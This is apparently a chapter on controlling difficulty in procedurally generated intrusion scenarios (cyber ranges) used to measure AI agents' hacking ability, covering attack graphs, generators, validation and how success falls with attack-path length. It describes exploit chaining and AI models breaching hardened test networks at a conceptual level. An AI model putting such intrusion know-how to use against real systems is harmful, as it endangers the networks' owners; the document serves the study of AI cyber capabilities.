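# Controlling difficulty in procedurally generated intrusion scenarios

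## Generated intrusion scenarios and what their difficulty means

A procedurally generated intrusion scenario is a practice computer network that a program has laid out, containing a goal for an attacker to reach. Researchers use them to measure how well AI agents can break into computer systems. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results, so that the model can work for hundreds of turns without human help.

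A practice network of this kind is called a cyber range. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, which may mix real and virtual components. For testing AI, it also matters that an attack cannot escape the range and that a program can check what the agent achieved.

Most ranges used to evaluate AI agents were designed by experts, by hand and one at a time. A scenario generator builds many different ranges from adjustable settings, called generator parameters, such as the number of machines or the length of the route to the target. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) released 100,000 networks produced by its generator. Generators appeal to designers because changing a parameter might make a range harder. Whether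 it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "harder" means.

### A small example network

An invented company has ten machines. Its public website runs on an entry server, the only machine the agent can reach at the start. The other nine machines are split between two internal segments, which are parts of the network separated by a firewall. The office segment holds an application server, an administrator's workstation and three ordinary workstations. The data segment holds the customer database, which is the target, along with a backup server and two file servers. The entry server can open connections into the office segment. Only the application server and the administrator's workstation can open connections into the data segment. One monitor logs the traffic between the two segments.

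An agent could take over the entry server, use it to break into the application server, find the database password there and log in to the database. This ordered series of compromises is an attack path, and each compromise is a hop, so this path has three hops. The agent can get the password for the last hop only by completing the hop before. This is exploit chaining, in which one compromise yields what the agent needs for the next. A longer path, through the administrator's workstation and the backup server, takes four hops.

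An attack graph combines all the paths into one object. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) defines it as a tuple G = (S, →, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, → gives the possible moves between them, S₀ holds the states in which an attack can begin, and Sₛ holds the states in which the attacker has won. An attack is a sequence of moves from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ. The nodes are states of the network rather than machines, which matters for chaining. An agent that controls only the entry server is at one node, and an agent that also controls the application server, and so has the password, is at another. Only the second node has a direct move into the database.

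Branching is the number of options the agent has at a given point. Once the agent controls the entry server, it can see five machines in the office segment. Two lead onward, and the other three are workstations that lead nowhere. Those workstations and the two file servers are background hosts, ordinary machines that are not on any attack path. If the designer renamed one file server "payroll archive" and gave it a login page that looked easy to break, it would become a decoy host, a machine placed to attract and mislead an attacker. If it also reported every contact, it would be a honeypot.

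The monitor adds detection by covering a link that both attack paths must cross, but it does not record anything the agent does inside the office segment. Detection density describes how much of a network is monitored and how likely each action is to raise an alert.

An evaluator could run this network in an abstract simulator, which stores the machines as data and updates them by rule. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim works this way, and *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) notes that it executes no real attack code. The evaluator could instead use a range, a set of running machines that are usually virtual. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes ranges as closer to actual networks but slower and harder to scale. Running machines also have complications that simulators leave out. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) lists several,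 including exploits that do not match the installed software version, results that arrive late or only indirectly, and services that behave unpredictably.

### Three meanings of difficulty

How hard is the ten-machine network? The question has three quite different answers.

Intended difficulty is how hard the designer meant a scenario to be. Skandylas and Asplund use "difficulty" to mean the effort needed to complete a scenario, which their generator's settings can tune. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a benchmark with eight enterprise-like ranges, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use "difficulty level" to mean how much the agent is told in advance, while the network stays the same. Their highest-numbered level gives the most help. Both usages are reasonable, but levels from one can't be compared with levels from the other.

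Structural difficulty is calculated from the attack graph. The simplest measure is the fewest hops from start to target, which is three in the ten-machine network. Analysts have computed such figures since Phillips and Swiler introduced attack graphs in 1998, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) explains how to use edge weights and shortest paths to estimate the probability of success or the time to success. Structural measures take little computation and are available before any agent has run. However, a bare hop count treats a forgotten default password and a flaw that nobody has yet discovered as the same single hop. Structural measures also leave out any part of the graph the designer doesn't know about.

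The second weakness has occurred in practice. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened with many standard defences. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a misconfigured router let the tested models reach protected internal services without first compromising the external hosts, so the real graph had a shorter route than the drawn one. Generated ranges carry the same risk. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, keep a generated range only if an automated attacker has completed its planned path, and they note that this does not rule out other paths.

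Observed difficulty is the success rate of a given agent under a given budget, where the budget is the limit on turns, tokens or time in one run. A generator parameter works if changing it changes how often agents succeed, so only observed difficulty can show that it works. A designer's label and a hop count are both guesses about the success rate, although the hop count is calculated. The direct test is to run the same agent on matched variants, which are scenarios identical except for one parameter. For example, one could add forty background hosts to the ten-machine network, leave both attack paths unchanged and see whether the success rate falls. A structural figure such as hop count can replace these runs only after tests show that it tracks the success rate closely.

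Observed difficulty depends on the agent as well as the scenario. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it in the same round of tests. The spread is smaller but still wide on RangeBench, a generated benchmark built by Jiang and colleagues, where four agents facing identical ranges succeeded in 55.7%, 41.2%, 36.2% and 23.5% of runs.

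Difficulty also depends on the time budget. RangeBench allows an agent one hour per run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a one-hour limit would have turned at least half, and probably all, of its successes into failures.

Psychologists who write exams met this problem long ago, and AI evaluators have borrowed their tool, item response theory. Its simplest version gives each agent a an ability θₐ and each task t a difficulty βₜ, and sets

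P(success) = σ(θₐ − βₜ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equivalently, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the agent's ability minus the scenario's difficulty, θₐ − βₜ. For a scenario of difficulty 1, an agent of ability 0 succeeds 27% of the time and an agent of ability 2 succeeds 73% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues for this approach over average failure rates, which also depend on how capable the tested agents were and so make a scenario look hard if only weak agents have tried it.

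*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that the fitted β can reflect other things besides difficulty, including how strict the scoring is, how familiar the task is and whether the task is feasible, just as θ reflects the scaffold as well as the model.

The formula also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives some reason to doubt this. Irregular sorts challenges on real software and hardware into labelled difficulty bands. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Gaps of a few points may be noise, but it is hard to attribute the Easy results to noise, because GPT-6 Astra's solve rate was at least 24 points higher there than in the other two bands and GPT-5.6 Sol's was no higher. These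 challenges are not generated networks, but the same caution applies. A generator parameter might greatly affect difficulty for one agent and hardly affect it for another, so a finding about a parameter should name the agents tested.

### The scores

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts on the ten-machine network and always takes the three-hop path. Four runs reach the database, two stop after the application server, one stops after the entry server, and three never reach the entry server. Jiang and colleagues define a set of scores that applies to this case.

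| Score | Definition | The ten invented runs |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | Share of runs that reach the final objective | 40% |
| Hop-k success | Share of runs that complete the first k hops in order | 70%, 60% and 40% for k = 1, 2 and 3 |
| Average progress | Deepest hop reached divided by path length, averaged over runs | 57% |
| Cost | Median tool calls and median time per run | Depends on the agent |

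A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command. Average progress is the mean of the hop-k rates, here (70 + 60 + 40) / 3, so it adds no information beyond those rates. It is a convenient single number, but it treats every hop as an equal share of the intrusion, which may be far from true.

Low resource use can mean that an agent was efficient or that it gave up. The weakest of the four RangeBench agents used a median of 86 tool calls, compared with 138 to 152 for the other three, and Jiang and colleagues connect its low success with stopping early. Resource use is most informative when agents have equal success rates. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and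 $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Success rates in the following chapters refer to single attempts unless stated otherwise. Some benchmarks give an agent several attempts and count the task as solved if any succeeds, which produces higher rates. Rates from small samples are also imprecise. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) criticize security benchmarks for usually reporting a single run or a mean, although the same agent can get very different results on the same task.

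### Why evaluators want to adjust difficulty

Fixed ranges quickly become too easy for the best models. The Last Ones is a 32-step AISI range that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In later testing it succeeded in 6 of 10, and it also completed AISI's other range, an industrial control system it had previously failed to complete, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had already warned in April that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing the best models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reached a similar conclusion. Zero Energy, a range that was part of the response, took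 five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

An evaluator learns almost nothing about an agent's ability from a range that the agent always solves or never solves. Under the item response formula, the information one run gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A scenario that the agent solves 95% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information per run as one it solves half the time. With working difficulty controls, an evaluator could keep producing scenarios that agents solve about half the time, even as the agents improve.

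Leakage is the other reason a fixed test becomes less useful over time. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which a player must retrieve a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says that people who play them competitively publish the solutions, so the answers are effectively online. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect fixed security benchmarks to become outdated as models train on the benchmark data, and they suggest systems that regularly generate new tasks of calibrated difficulty. New scenarios may solve only part of the problem. The same paper offers an untested hypothesis that a model trained on a benchmark's format can improve without having seen any particular item. Ranges from a single generator are probably similar enough for this to be a concern.

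A single pass or fail result also gives little information about an agent's ability. In AISI's April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average but never finished, so a pass mark alone would put it level with a model that could not complete the first step. Counting steps helps, but it only shows where an agent stopped on one particular network. The agent may have stopped because of the length of the path, one awkward exploit or a distraction along the way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites results on a 32-step simulated corporate network in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. These averages don't show which features of the network produced this large gap, but scenarios that differ in one feature at a time could.

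Ghanem points out that a program that assembles a range from interchangeable weaknesses has trouble linking the machines in a coherent story, for example by placing a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is laid out. Real intruders rely on such clues, so a generator that leaves them out may control difficulty very well, but for a task that differs slightly from an intrusion.

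## How generators turn settings into solvable scenarios

A password or document that leads from one machine to the next makes a generated range more realistic, but the generator can put it in the wrong place. If the only copy of the database password is on the database server itself, no agent can reach the target. The generator therefore has to vary the network as its settings require while keeping the scenario solvable, meaning that at least one attack path works.

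Unsolvable scenarios distort any measurement of difficulty, because every agent fails them and they look like the hardest in the set. The distortion is worst when their share changes with a setting. Suppose 5% of a generator's short-path scenarios are unsolvable, and 30% of its long-path ones. An agent that solves every solvable scenario would score 95% on short paths and 70% on long ones. The 25-point gap would look like an effect of path length on difficulty, but it would come entirely from the unsolvable scenarios.

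### Random sampling with repairs

The simplest approach is to generate a network at random and then fix whatever would make the scenario unsolvable. Researchers have mostly used this approach to train reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error over millions of simulated actions. These agents are much narrower than language models because they choose from a fixed set of scans and exploits.

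*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes the simulator that Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released as NASim in 2019. Its generator takes the number of machines and the number of exploitable services as settings. It puts one machine in a buffer zone facing the internet, one in a sensitive subnet (a separate segment of the network), and the rest in user subnets of up to five machines each, which it joins in a branching tree. One target is in the sensitive subnet and another is at the end of a branch. The generator draws the firewall rules at random, but it always lets neighbouring subnets reach at least one exploitable service in each subnet, so an attacker can keep moving through the network.

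This layout ties the depth of the tree to the number of machines, M. With 15 machines the tree has three user subnets on two levels, and with 40 it has eight on four levels. Raising M will therefore often lengthen the path to one of the targets, so a fall in success could come from either the larger network or the longer path.

*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) is a rebuilt version of NASim that runs on graphics processors, which makes it up to 80 times faster. It also gives the designer more control over the network.

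| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 26-host experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Number of machines | 26 |
| Subnets | Number of segments | 10 |
| Topology density | Chance that one subnet can open connections to another | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Service and process density | How common exploitable software is | 0.7 |
| Sensitive-host density | Chance that a host is a target | 0.15 |

The generator scatters the hosts across the subnets, gives each host an operating system and some exploitable software, and randomly chooses which hosts are targets. It then checks the network against two rules and adds the minimum software needed to satisfy them. Every subnet must contain a host with an exploitable service, so that an attacker who can reach the subnet can also get into it. Every target must have both an exploitable service and an exploitable process, because the attacker has to get in and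 then gain higher privileges. Finally, the generator draws the connections between subnets, treating each direction separately.

Some subnets have no route from the attacker and drop out of the scenario, so topology density also affects the scenario's size. In the 26-host networks, each internal subnet can open connections to an average of about 0.3 other internal subnets at the lowest density and 1.4 at the highest. At the lowest density, much of the network is out of reach and the scenario is small, while at the highest, the attacker can reach most hosts and usually has more targets to take. Simon and colleagues describe their densest 40-host networks as predominantly hard, even though the additional routes might seem to make them easier.

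Simon and colleagues also tested how well agents handle unfamiliar networks. They trained agents at three densities and evaluated each one on 50 networks at each of five densities. With 16 hosts, the training density made no meaningful difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at every density, including densities higher than any they had trained on. Simon and colleagues think this is because sparse networks contain many short tasks, which an agent can master before it meets long ones.

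The training method also had a very large effect. On the 26-host networks, agents trained at the highest density on a new random network each time solved about 19% of the evaluation scenarios on average. Agents with the same architecture and training density solved over 90% when their training kept returning to the networks where they had most left to learn. The evaluation scenarios were equally dense in both cases, so calibrating the generator with only one of these agents would give a badly misleading estimate of how hard its networks are.

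At 40 hosts, the better of two standard learning algorithms solved about 37% of new networks and the other about 15%. Host count alone can't explain these low rates, because the 40-host setup also has more subnets, different densities and a longer step limit. The study of unfamiliar networks varied only topology density, so it doesn't show how the agents would perform if, for example, vulnerabilities were rarer.

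C-CyberBattleSim, a descendant of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, draws even the settings at random, from ranges that the designer chooses. Its creators, Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment, presented it in *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025). They aimed to produce agents that could work on different networks without retraining. The example settings in C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation* allow 10 to 100 machines, one to three services on each, and exploits that work 60% to 100% of the time.

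The generator chooses services based on how common they are on real devices. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Data Scraping*, the device counts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and the vulnerabilities come from the US National Vulnerability Database. Each service gets a weight of 1 + log(device count). With natural logarithms, a service on 1,000 devices gets about 2.4 times the weight of a service on ten, so rare software still appears fairly often. Using realistic software doesn't ensure that the network layout is realistic. Adewunmi, in *TIE Grammar*, proposes generating the layout from rules whose probabilities come from real network data.

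C-CyberBattleSim also scores each scenario's complexity. A configuration file sets which features raise the score and which lower it. More machines raise it, and a better chance of discovering neighbouring machines lowers it. The program puts the least complex scenarios in the training set and the most complex in the test set. The designers assumed how each feature affects difficulty, so the score measures intended difficulty. The split also makes poor test results hard to interpret, because the test networks are more complex and less familiar.

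### Locks and keys

Repair works well for a local fault, such as a missing service. A misplaced password is harder to fix, because whether an attacker can reach it depends on the rest of the network. Skandylas and Asplund avoid misplaced passwords by placing things in an order that prevents them.

Their generator starts with Alloy, a tool that finds every arrangement satisfying a set of logical rules, up to a size limit. The designer lists the subsystems the network must contain, such as a web application and a login service, and states rules about them, for instance that the web application requires the login service. Five subsystems yield 27 layouts, or 15,552 networks counting the variations inside each subsystem. Twelve subsystems yield about 11.5 million networks.

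The generator then turns the network into a task, using a method borrowed from the design of video-game quests. A lock is a barrier between parts of the network, and its key is whatever gets the attacker past it, such as a password. The designer chooses how many locks to add, and the program puts each one between a randomly chosen router and some of that router's links. It places the keys as follows:

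1. Take away every locked link, so that the network falls apart into separate pieces.
2. Choose one piece at random and put the attacker's starting point in it. This piece is the reachable region.
3. Pick a lock on the edge of the reachable region and put its key somewhere inside the region.
4. Add everything behind that lock to the region, and repeat from step 3 until every lock has a key.

If the only lock in the ten-machine network from the previous chapter is the firewall in front of the data segment, removing the locked links splits the network into two pieces. One contains the entry server and the office segment, and the other contains the data segment. If the attacker starts at the entry server, the generator can put the key on the application server or any workstation, but not on the backup server, which is behind the lock.

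The guarantee follows by induction. At the start, the attacker can reach the whole initial region without a key. Each new key lies inside the current region, so the attacker can fetch it, open the lock and reach the larger region. Because the original network was connected, the region eventually covers all of it. The program can therefore put an objective in any subsystem, though it favours those that hold neither the starting point nor a key.

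Reaching a subsystem is no use if the attacker can't do anything there. Skandylas and Asplund therefore describe each task t by the capabilities it needs and the capabilities it yields. The program keeps a set K of everything the attacker could obtain and applies one rule to the tasks again and again:

if needs(t) ⊆ K, then replace K with K ∪ gains(t).

The generator stops when a full pass adds no capabilities to K. It then attaches keys and objectives only to capabilities in K, each of which the attacker can reach through a feasible sequence of tasks. In the paper's small example, the attacker needs five tasks to collect a key and three to complete an objective.

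These proofs are about a model, and they hold in the simulator because an exploit there does exactly what its description says. For virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund also require that a working exploit exist for each vulnerability and that no exploit crash a machine or cut a connection. Even in the simulator, "solvable" means only that a path exists. Tasks can fail at random and every action uses up part of a fixed budget, so an attacker on the right path can still exhaust the budget before reaching the goal.

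The proofs also don't rule out scenarios that are too easy. If a subnet has two links to the rest of the network and the program locks only one, the attacker can go in through the other and never needs the key. A setting of three locks therefore means that the attacker needs at most three keys.

Skandylas and Asplund measured difficulty as the average number of tasks needed to complete all the objectives. They calculated it for networks of 3 to 12 subsystems with one to three locks and objectives, and found that both network size and the number of locks and objectives affected it. Like a hop count, the task count is a structural measure that doesn't reflect how hard each step is. It may well track success rates, but they ran no agents, so the study doesn't show whether doubling the number of tasks would halve an agent's success rate or barely change it.

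### Combining attacks that already work

The lock-and-key proof assumes that the exploits work, but in many ranges generated with real software, they don't. RangeFactory, Jiang and colleagues' generator, starts from vulnerabilities that an agent has already exploited.

It started with 257 public environments, each containing software with a known vulnerability. An agent attacked each environment. If the attack succeeded, another agent used the foothold to test what the attacker had gained, such as the ability to run commands, read files or reach other machines. Only gains that a test confirmed could count later. This yielded 239 usable components, each with a record of what the exploit needs, what it provides and which steps worked.

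RangeFactory then fits the components into templates. Jiang and colleagues used five network layouts, each with three tiers and one vulnerable machine per tier, so every intended path has three hops. The program fills the tiers in order and rejects any component that needs capabilities the earlier hops don't provide. For example, if the first exploit only lets the attacker read files, the next can't require running commands. This works like the rule for K, except that the capabilities come from tests. The program also rejects exploits whose recorded requirements conflict with the template, such as one that needs a connection the network would block.

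Of 23,789 proposed combinations, 1,840 passed these checks. RangeFactory then deployed each of these candidates and gave a language-model agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 300 turns and one hour to carry out the whole attack with access to the recorded steps. The agent completed the attack in 1,148 candidates, which became the benchmark RangeBench. Validation is slow. The first pass took an average of 16.2 minutes per candidate, while Skandylas and Asplund's program generated 100 networks in under 11 minutes without running any of them.

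RangeBench's 1,148 ranges contain 287 distinct chains of vulnerabilities, each in four variants with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Only the background hosts change between variants, while the vulnerable machines and the information given to the agent stay the same, so RangeBench can isolate the effect of network size. Every chain has three hops, so the benchmark can't be used to compare success on separately built short and long paths. It also contains no branching attack paths.

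To test how much of this checking is necessary, Jiang and colleagues composed 200 ranges with each of four levels of checking and ran the same validation on all of them.

| What the generator checked before combining components | Ranges that started up correctly | Ranges with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random combination) | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Published descriptions of the vulnerabilities | 91.0% | 13.5% |
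| Tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| Tested capabilities and recorded running requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Random combination produced a working chain only one time in 25. Testing what each exploit provides helped most, and worked much better than relying on published descriptions. The share of ranges that started up correctly barely changed, so a designer who checked only that the machines were running would have learned little about whether an attack was possible.

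The 60% also depends on how much help the validating agent received. With full checking, it completed 89 of the 200 attacks at the first attempt. Another 100 turns on attacks it seemed to have mishandled would have raised the total to 103, and a diagnosis of what had gone wrong raised it to 120, all on the same ranges.

### What validation removes

A completed attack is very strong evidence that a range is solvable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it isn't. RangeFactory dropped 692 candidates, probably a mixture of broken ranges and ranges that were too hard for the validating agent. Losing the hard ones is a problem for anyone building a difficulty ladder, who needs them for the top levels.

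Jiang and colleagues checked for such losses by giving 150 of the rejected ranges to a stronger agent, Kimi-K3, with the same materials and budget. It completed 12 (8%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 13.5%). If that rate held for all 692 rejections, about 55 solvable ranges would be missing from the benchmark. Even if Kimi-K3 failed all 55 under test conditions, adding them would lower its success rate only from 55.7% to about 53%. The real loss could be larger, since a human expert or a better agent might solve some of the 138 ranges that Kimi-K3 also failed.

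Filtering ranges with a validating agent can distort a comparison between settings more than it distorts an average. Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 short-path ranges and 20 of 100 long-path ranges, and all 200 are solvable. The validating agent rejects 10 of the short ones and 50 of the long ones, all of which the tested agent would have failed. The tested agent now scores 60 out of 90 on short paths and 20 out of 50 on long ones. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 27, which understates the effect of path length.

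RangeBench largely avoids this problem for network size, because every surviving chain appears in all four variants. However, a chain that the validating agent could complete only in a small network would be missing from all of them. The recorded attack steps also reduce the number of hard ranges that the filter removes, because they let the agent complete attacks it might never have worked out alone.

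*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) validates scenarios without requiring an agent to complete the attack. A language model can draft the scenario, and a conventional program matches each part to a catalogue of available software. The program rejects a scenario if any step needs something that no other step provides, or if steps depend on each other in a circle. It then deploys the scenario and checks that the services are running, the files are in place, permitted connections succeed and forbidden ones fail. All 226 scenarios in the released dataset, which contain 867 steps in total, passed.

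This method has the advantage of not removing scenarios for being hard, but it doesn't prove that the whole attack works. Acosta and colleagues can automatically test some of the steps that use purpose-built challenges, but they leave the steps on vulnerable hosts, 457 of the 867 steps, to participants or a separate attack tool. In RangeFactory, 70 of the 190 fully checked ranges that started up correctly had no completed attack, which suggests that this gap could matter. The proportion may be quite different in ScenarioForge, which uses other components and rules. Still, if an agent fails a ScenarioForge scenario, an evaluator can't assume that success was possible.

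Evaluators could keep more of the hard ranges by validating each hop separately. If an agent completes each hop 90% of the time, independently, it completes a ten-hop path in one attempt only 35% of the time, so a filter that relied on one full attempt would discard most solvable ranges. If evaluators instead restarted the agent from each foothold and allowed three attempts per hop, about 99% of those ranges would pass. They would still need to check that the hops work in sequence, since an early exploit could break something that a later one needs. A scripted replay of the successful steps could check this without the agent having to solve the whole path again.

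## Attack-path length

The ten-hop estimate at the end of the last chapter came from multiplying 90% by itself ten times. That is the simplest model of path length. If an agent completes every hop with the same probability p, and what happens on one hop has no effect on the next, its chance of completing a path of L hops is

P(L) = pᴸ.

Small differences in p, the probability of completing each hop, have a large effect on success rates over long paths. An agent that completes 95% of hops finishes a 32-hop path 19% of the time, and one that completes 99% finishes it 72% of the time. In the model, an agent's half-life is the path length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For p = 0.9, the half-life is 6.6 hops.

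Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the general form of this model, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a human would need for the task. The task doesn't have to divide into equal parts. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Applied to hops, this means an agent that finishes half of its nine-hop paths should finish about 80% of its three-hop paths.

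By definition, the chance of completing three hops is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second after the first, times the chance of completing the third after the first two. The independent-hop model adds the assumption that these three chances are equal. RangeBench can test this assumption because every run has an objective at each hop and a program records how many the agent reached.

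### Three hops on RangeBench

Jiang and colleagues report how often each agent reached the first and third objectives, but they report the rate for the second objective only for Kimi-K3. For the other three agents, the average progress score, which is the mean of the three rates, gives the second rate to within about 0.3 points.

| Agent | First objective | Second | Third | Third, if every hop were like the first (p³) | Average success per later hop |
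|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 40.2% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 24.8% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 19.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 8.7% | 73% |

The simplest model, which predicts the completion rate for the third objective from the first hop alone, gives a figure 15 to 17 percentage points too low for every agent. Kimi-K3 completed the first hop in 74% of its runs, but completed each later hop it reached about 87% of the time (64.2 / 73.8, then 55.7 / 64.2). The other agents also did better after the first hop.

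Longer attack paths are still harder to complete. Among runs that got past the first hop, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to finish, which Jiang and colleagues treat as their main finding. But the first hop stopped more runs than the other two hops combined. For GPT-5.6-Luna, 56% of runs failed at the first hop and another 21% failed later.

Kimi-K3 would finish about 21% of ten-hop runs if it succeeded 74% of the time on the first hop and 87% of the time on each of the other nine. If all ten hops were as hard as the first, it would finish about 5%. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the two figures are 2.6% and 0.03%. These are extrapolations far beyond the data, since no RangeBench path has more than three hops.

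The extrapolations are also fragile. Jiang and colleagues put a deliberately cautious margin of 8 points on each agent's overall success rate. Raising only Kimi-K3's third-objective rate from 47.7% to 63.7%, which stays within that margin, raises the ten-hop figure from 10% to 38%. Kimi-K3's median run also took 44.6 minutes of a one-hour limit, so a ten-hop attack would rarely fit, and the extrapolation makes sense only if the limit grows with the path.

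The per-hop rate also depends on what the agent knows. In the runs above, the agents knew which services to attack and which published vulnerabilities those services had. On the same set of ranges, Jiang and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 with only the entry address, the goal and the network layout. It passed the first hop in 52.5% of runs and finished in 19.9%, which implies a success rate of about 62% for each later hop. Extrapolating to ten hops in the same way gives a completion rate below 1%.

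### Why later hops look easier

The table doesn't establish that agents perform better once they are inside a network, because the runs that reach the second hop aren't a random sample of all runs.

Suppose 15% of Kimi-K3's runs could never have passed the first hop, perhaps because the exploit was beyond it, and every hop in the remaining 85% succeeded 87% of the time. The agent would reach the three objectives in 74%, 64% and 56% of runs, almost exactly the measured rates. No hop would be easier than any other, but the first would look harder because the 15% all fail there and are excluded from the success rates for later hops.

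Difficulty probably varies more gradually than that across chains. If an agent completes each hop 95% of the time on half the chains and 50% of the time on the other half, its success rate climbs from 72.5% on the first hop to 79% on the second and 85% on the third. The rate rises because runs on hard chains fail sooner, not because the agent improves. Easy chains make up half of the runs at the start, about two-thirds of those remaining after one hop and 78% after two. If p is a chain's per-hop success rate and L is the number of hops, the average of pᴸ over a mixture of chains is at least as large as the average p raised to the power L, so a mixed set of ranges has more long successes than its average hop rate suggests.

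This selection also biases the ten-hop extrapolation. In the half-and-half example, extending the average later-hop rate to ten hops gives 13%, but the true rate is 30% because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy chains. Kimi-K3's 21% could be too low for the same reason.

Results also vary between runs of the same agent on the same chain. If the agent makes a sound plan early, or happens to try the right service first, it is more likely to reach the second hop and to do well there. Refusals also count as failures, and an agent that refuses will probably do so at the beginning, which would again make the first hop look harder than it is.

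Selection can also hide the opposite trend. An agent might find each successive hop harder because it loses track of credentials and connections as the run grows longer, but the runs that reach later hops tend to be on easier chains, which can cancel out the decline. Ord concluded in early 2026 that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, draws from software tasks of different lengths can't support that conclusion, however precisely they are measured. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within every task is constant or rising.

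Repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure per hop changes with path length. If each hop succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that two separate runs both finish an L-hop path is p²ᴸ, the same as the chance that one run finishes a path of 2L hops. The two chances remain equal when averaged over easy and hard chains, provided that long and short paths have the same mixture. If pairs of runs both succeed more often than single runs on paths twice as long, the risk per hop must be rising with length somewhere. If they do so less often, it must be falling.

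Zhao applied the continuous version of this test to METR's data and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling risk. In one of two data releases, the results for the five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. The evidence in the other release was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short task continued. Zhao notes that the risk may only seem to rise because tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people.

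RangeBench has some of the data this test needs. Jiang and colleagues collected two fully informed runs of Kimi-K3 on nearly every range. If hops are independent, the share of ranges on which both runs reach the first objective should match the share of runs that reach the second, which is 64.2%. Anyone with the trajectories could check this.

Even a clear fall in success rate along the attack path could have two causes. The later exploits may be harder, or the agent may be worse at exploits of the same difficulty after a long run. RangeBench can't separate these causes, because the vulnerability at the third hop differs from the one at the first, and the agent attacks it from a compromised machine with less time left. Jiang and colleagues say that separating them would take runs from a standardised foothold, in which the evaluator places a fresh agent directly at the second or third hop.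 If fresh agents do better than agents that reached the same hop on the same chain, the long run itself is lowering performance. If they do no better, the difficulty of the exploit is the more likely cause.

Other tests suggest that both the length of an attack and the difficulty of its individual problems limit models. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that perform well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi-K3 kept track of a long attack much better than GLM-5.2, which often completed an early stage but solved nothing in the same suite. Kimi-K3 still had no verified solves in a harder set of vulnerability research challenges, where the individual problems were too difficult for it.

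### A 32-step range and a seven-step range

AISI researchers Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied much longer attacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, spans four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security. A step here is a checkpoint and doesn't always correspond to a hop, since some steps are reconnaissance and an agent may pass several on one machine.

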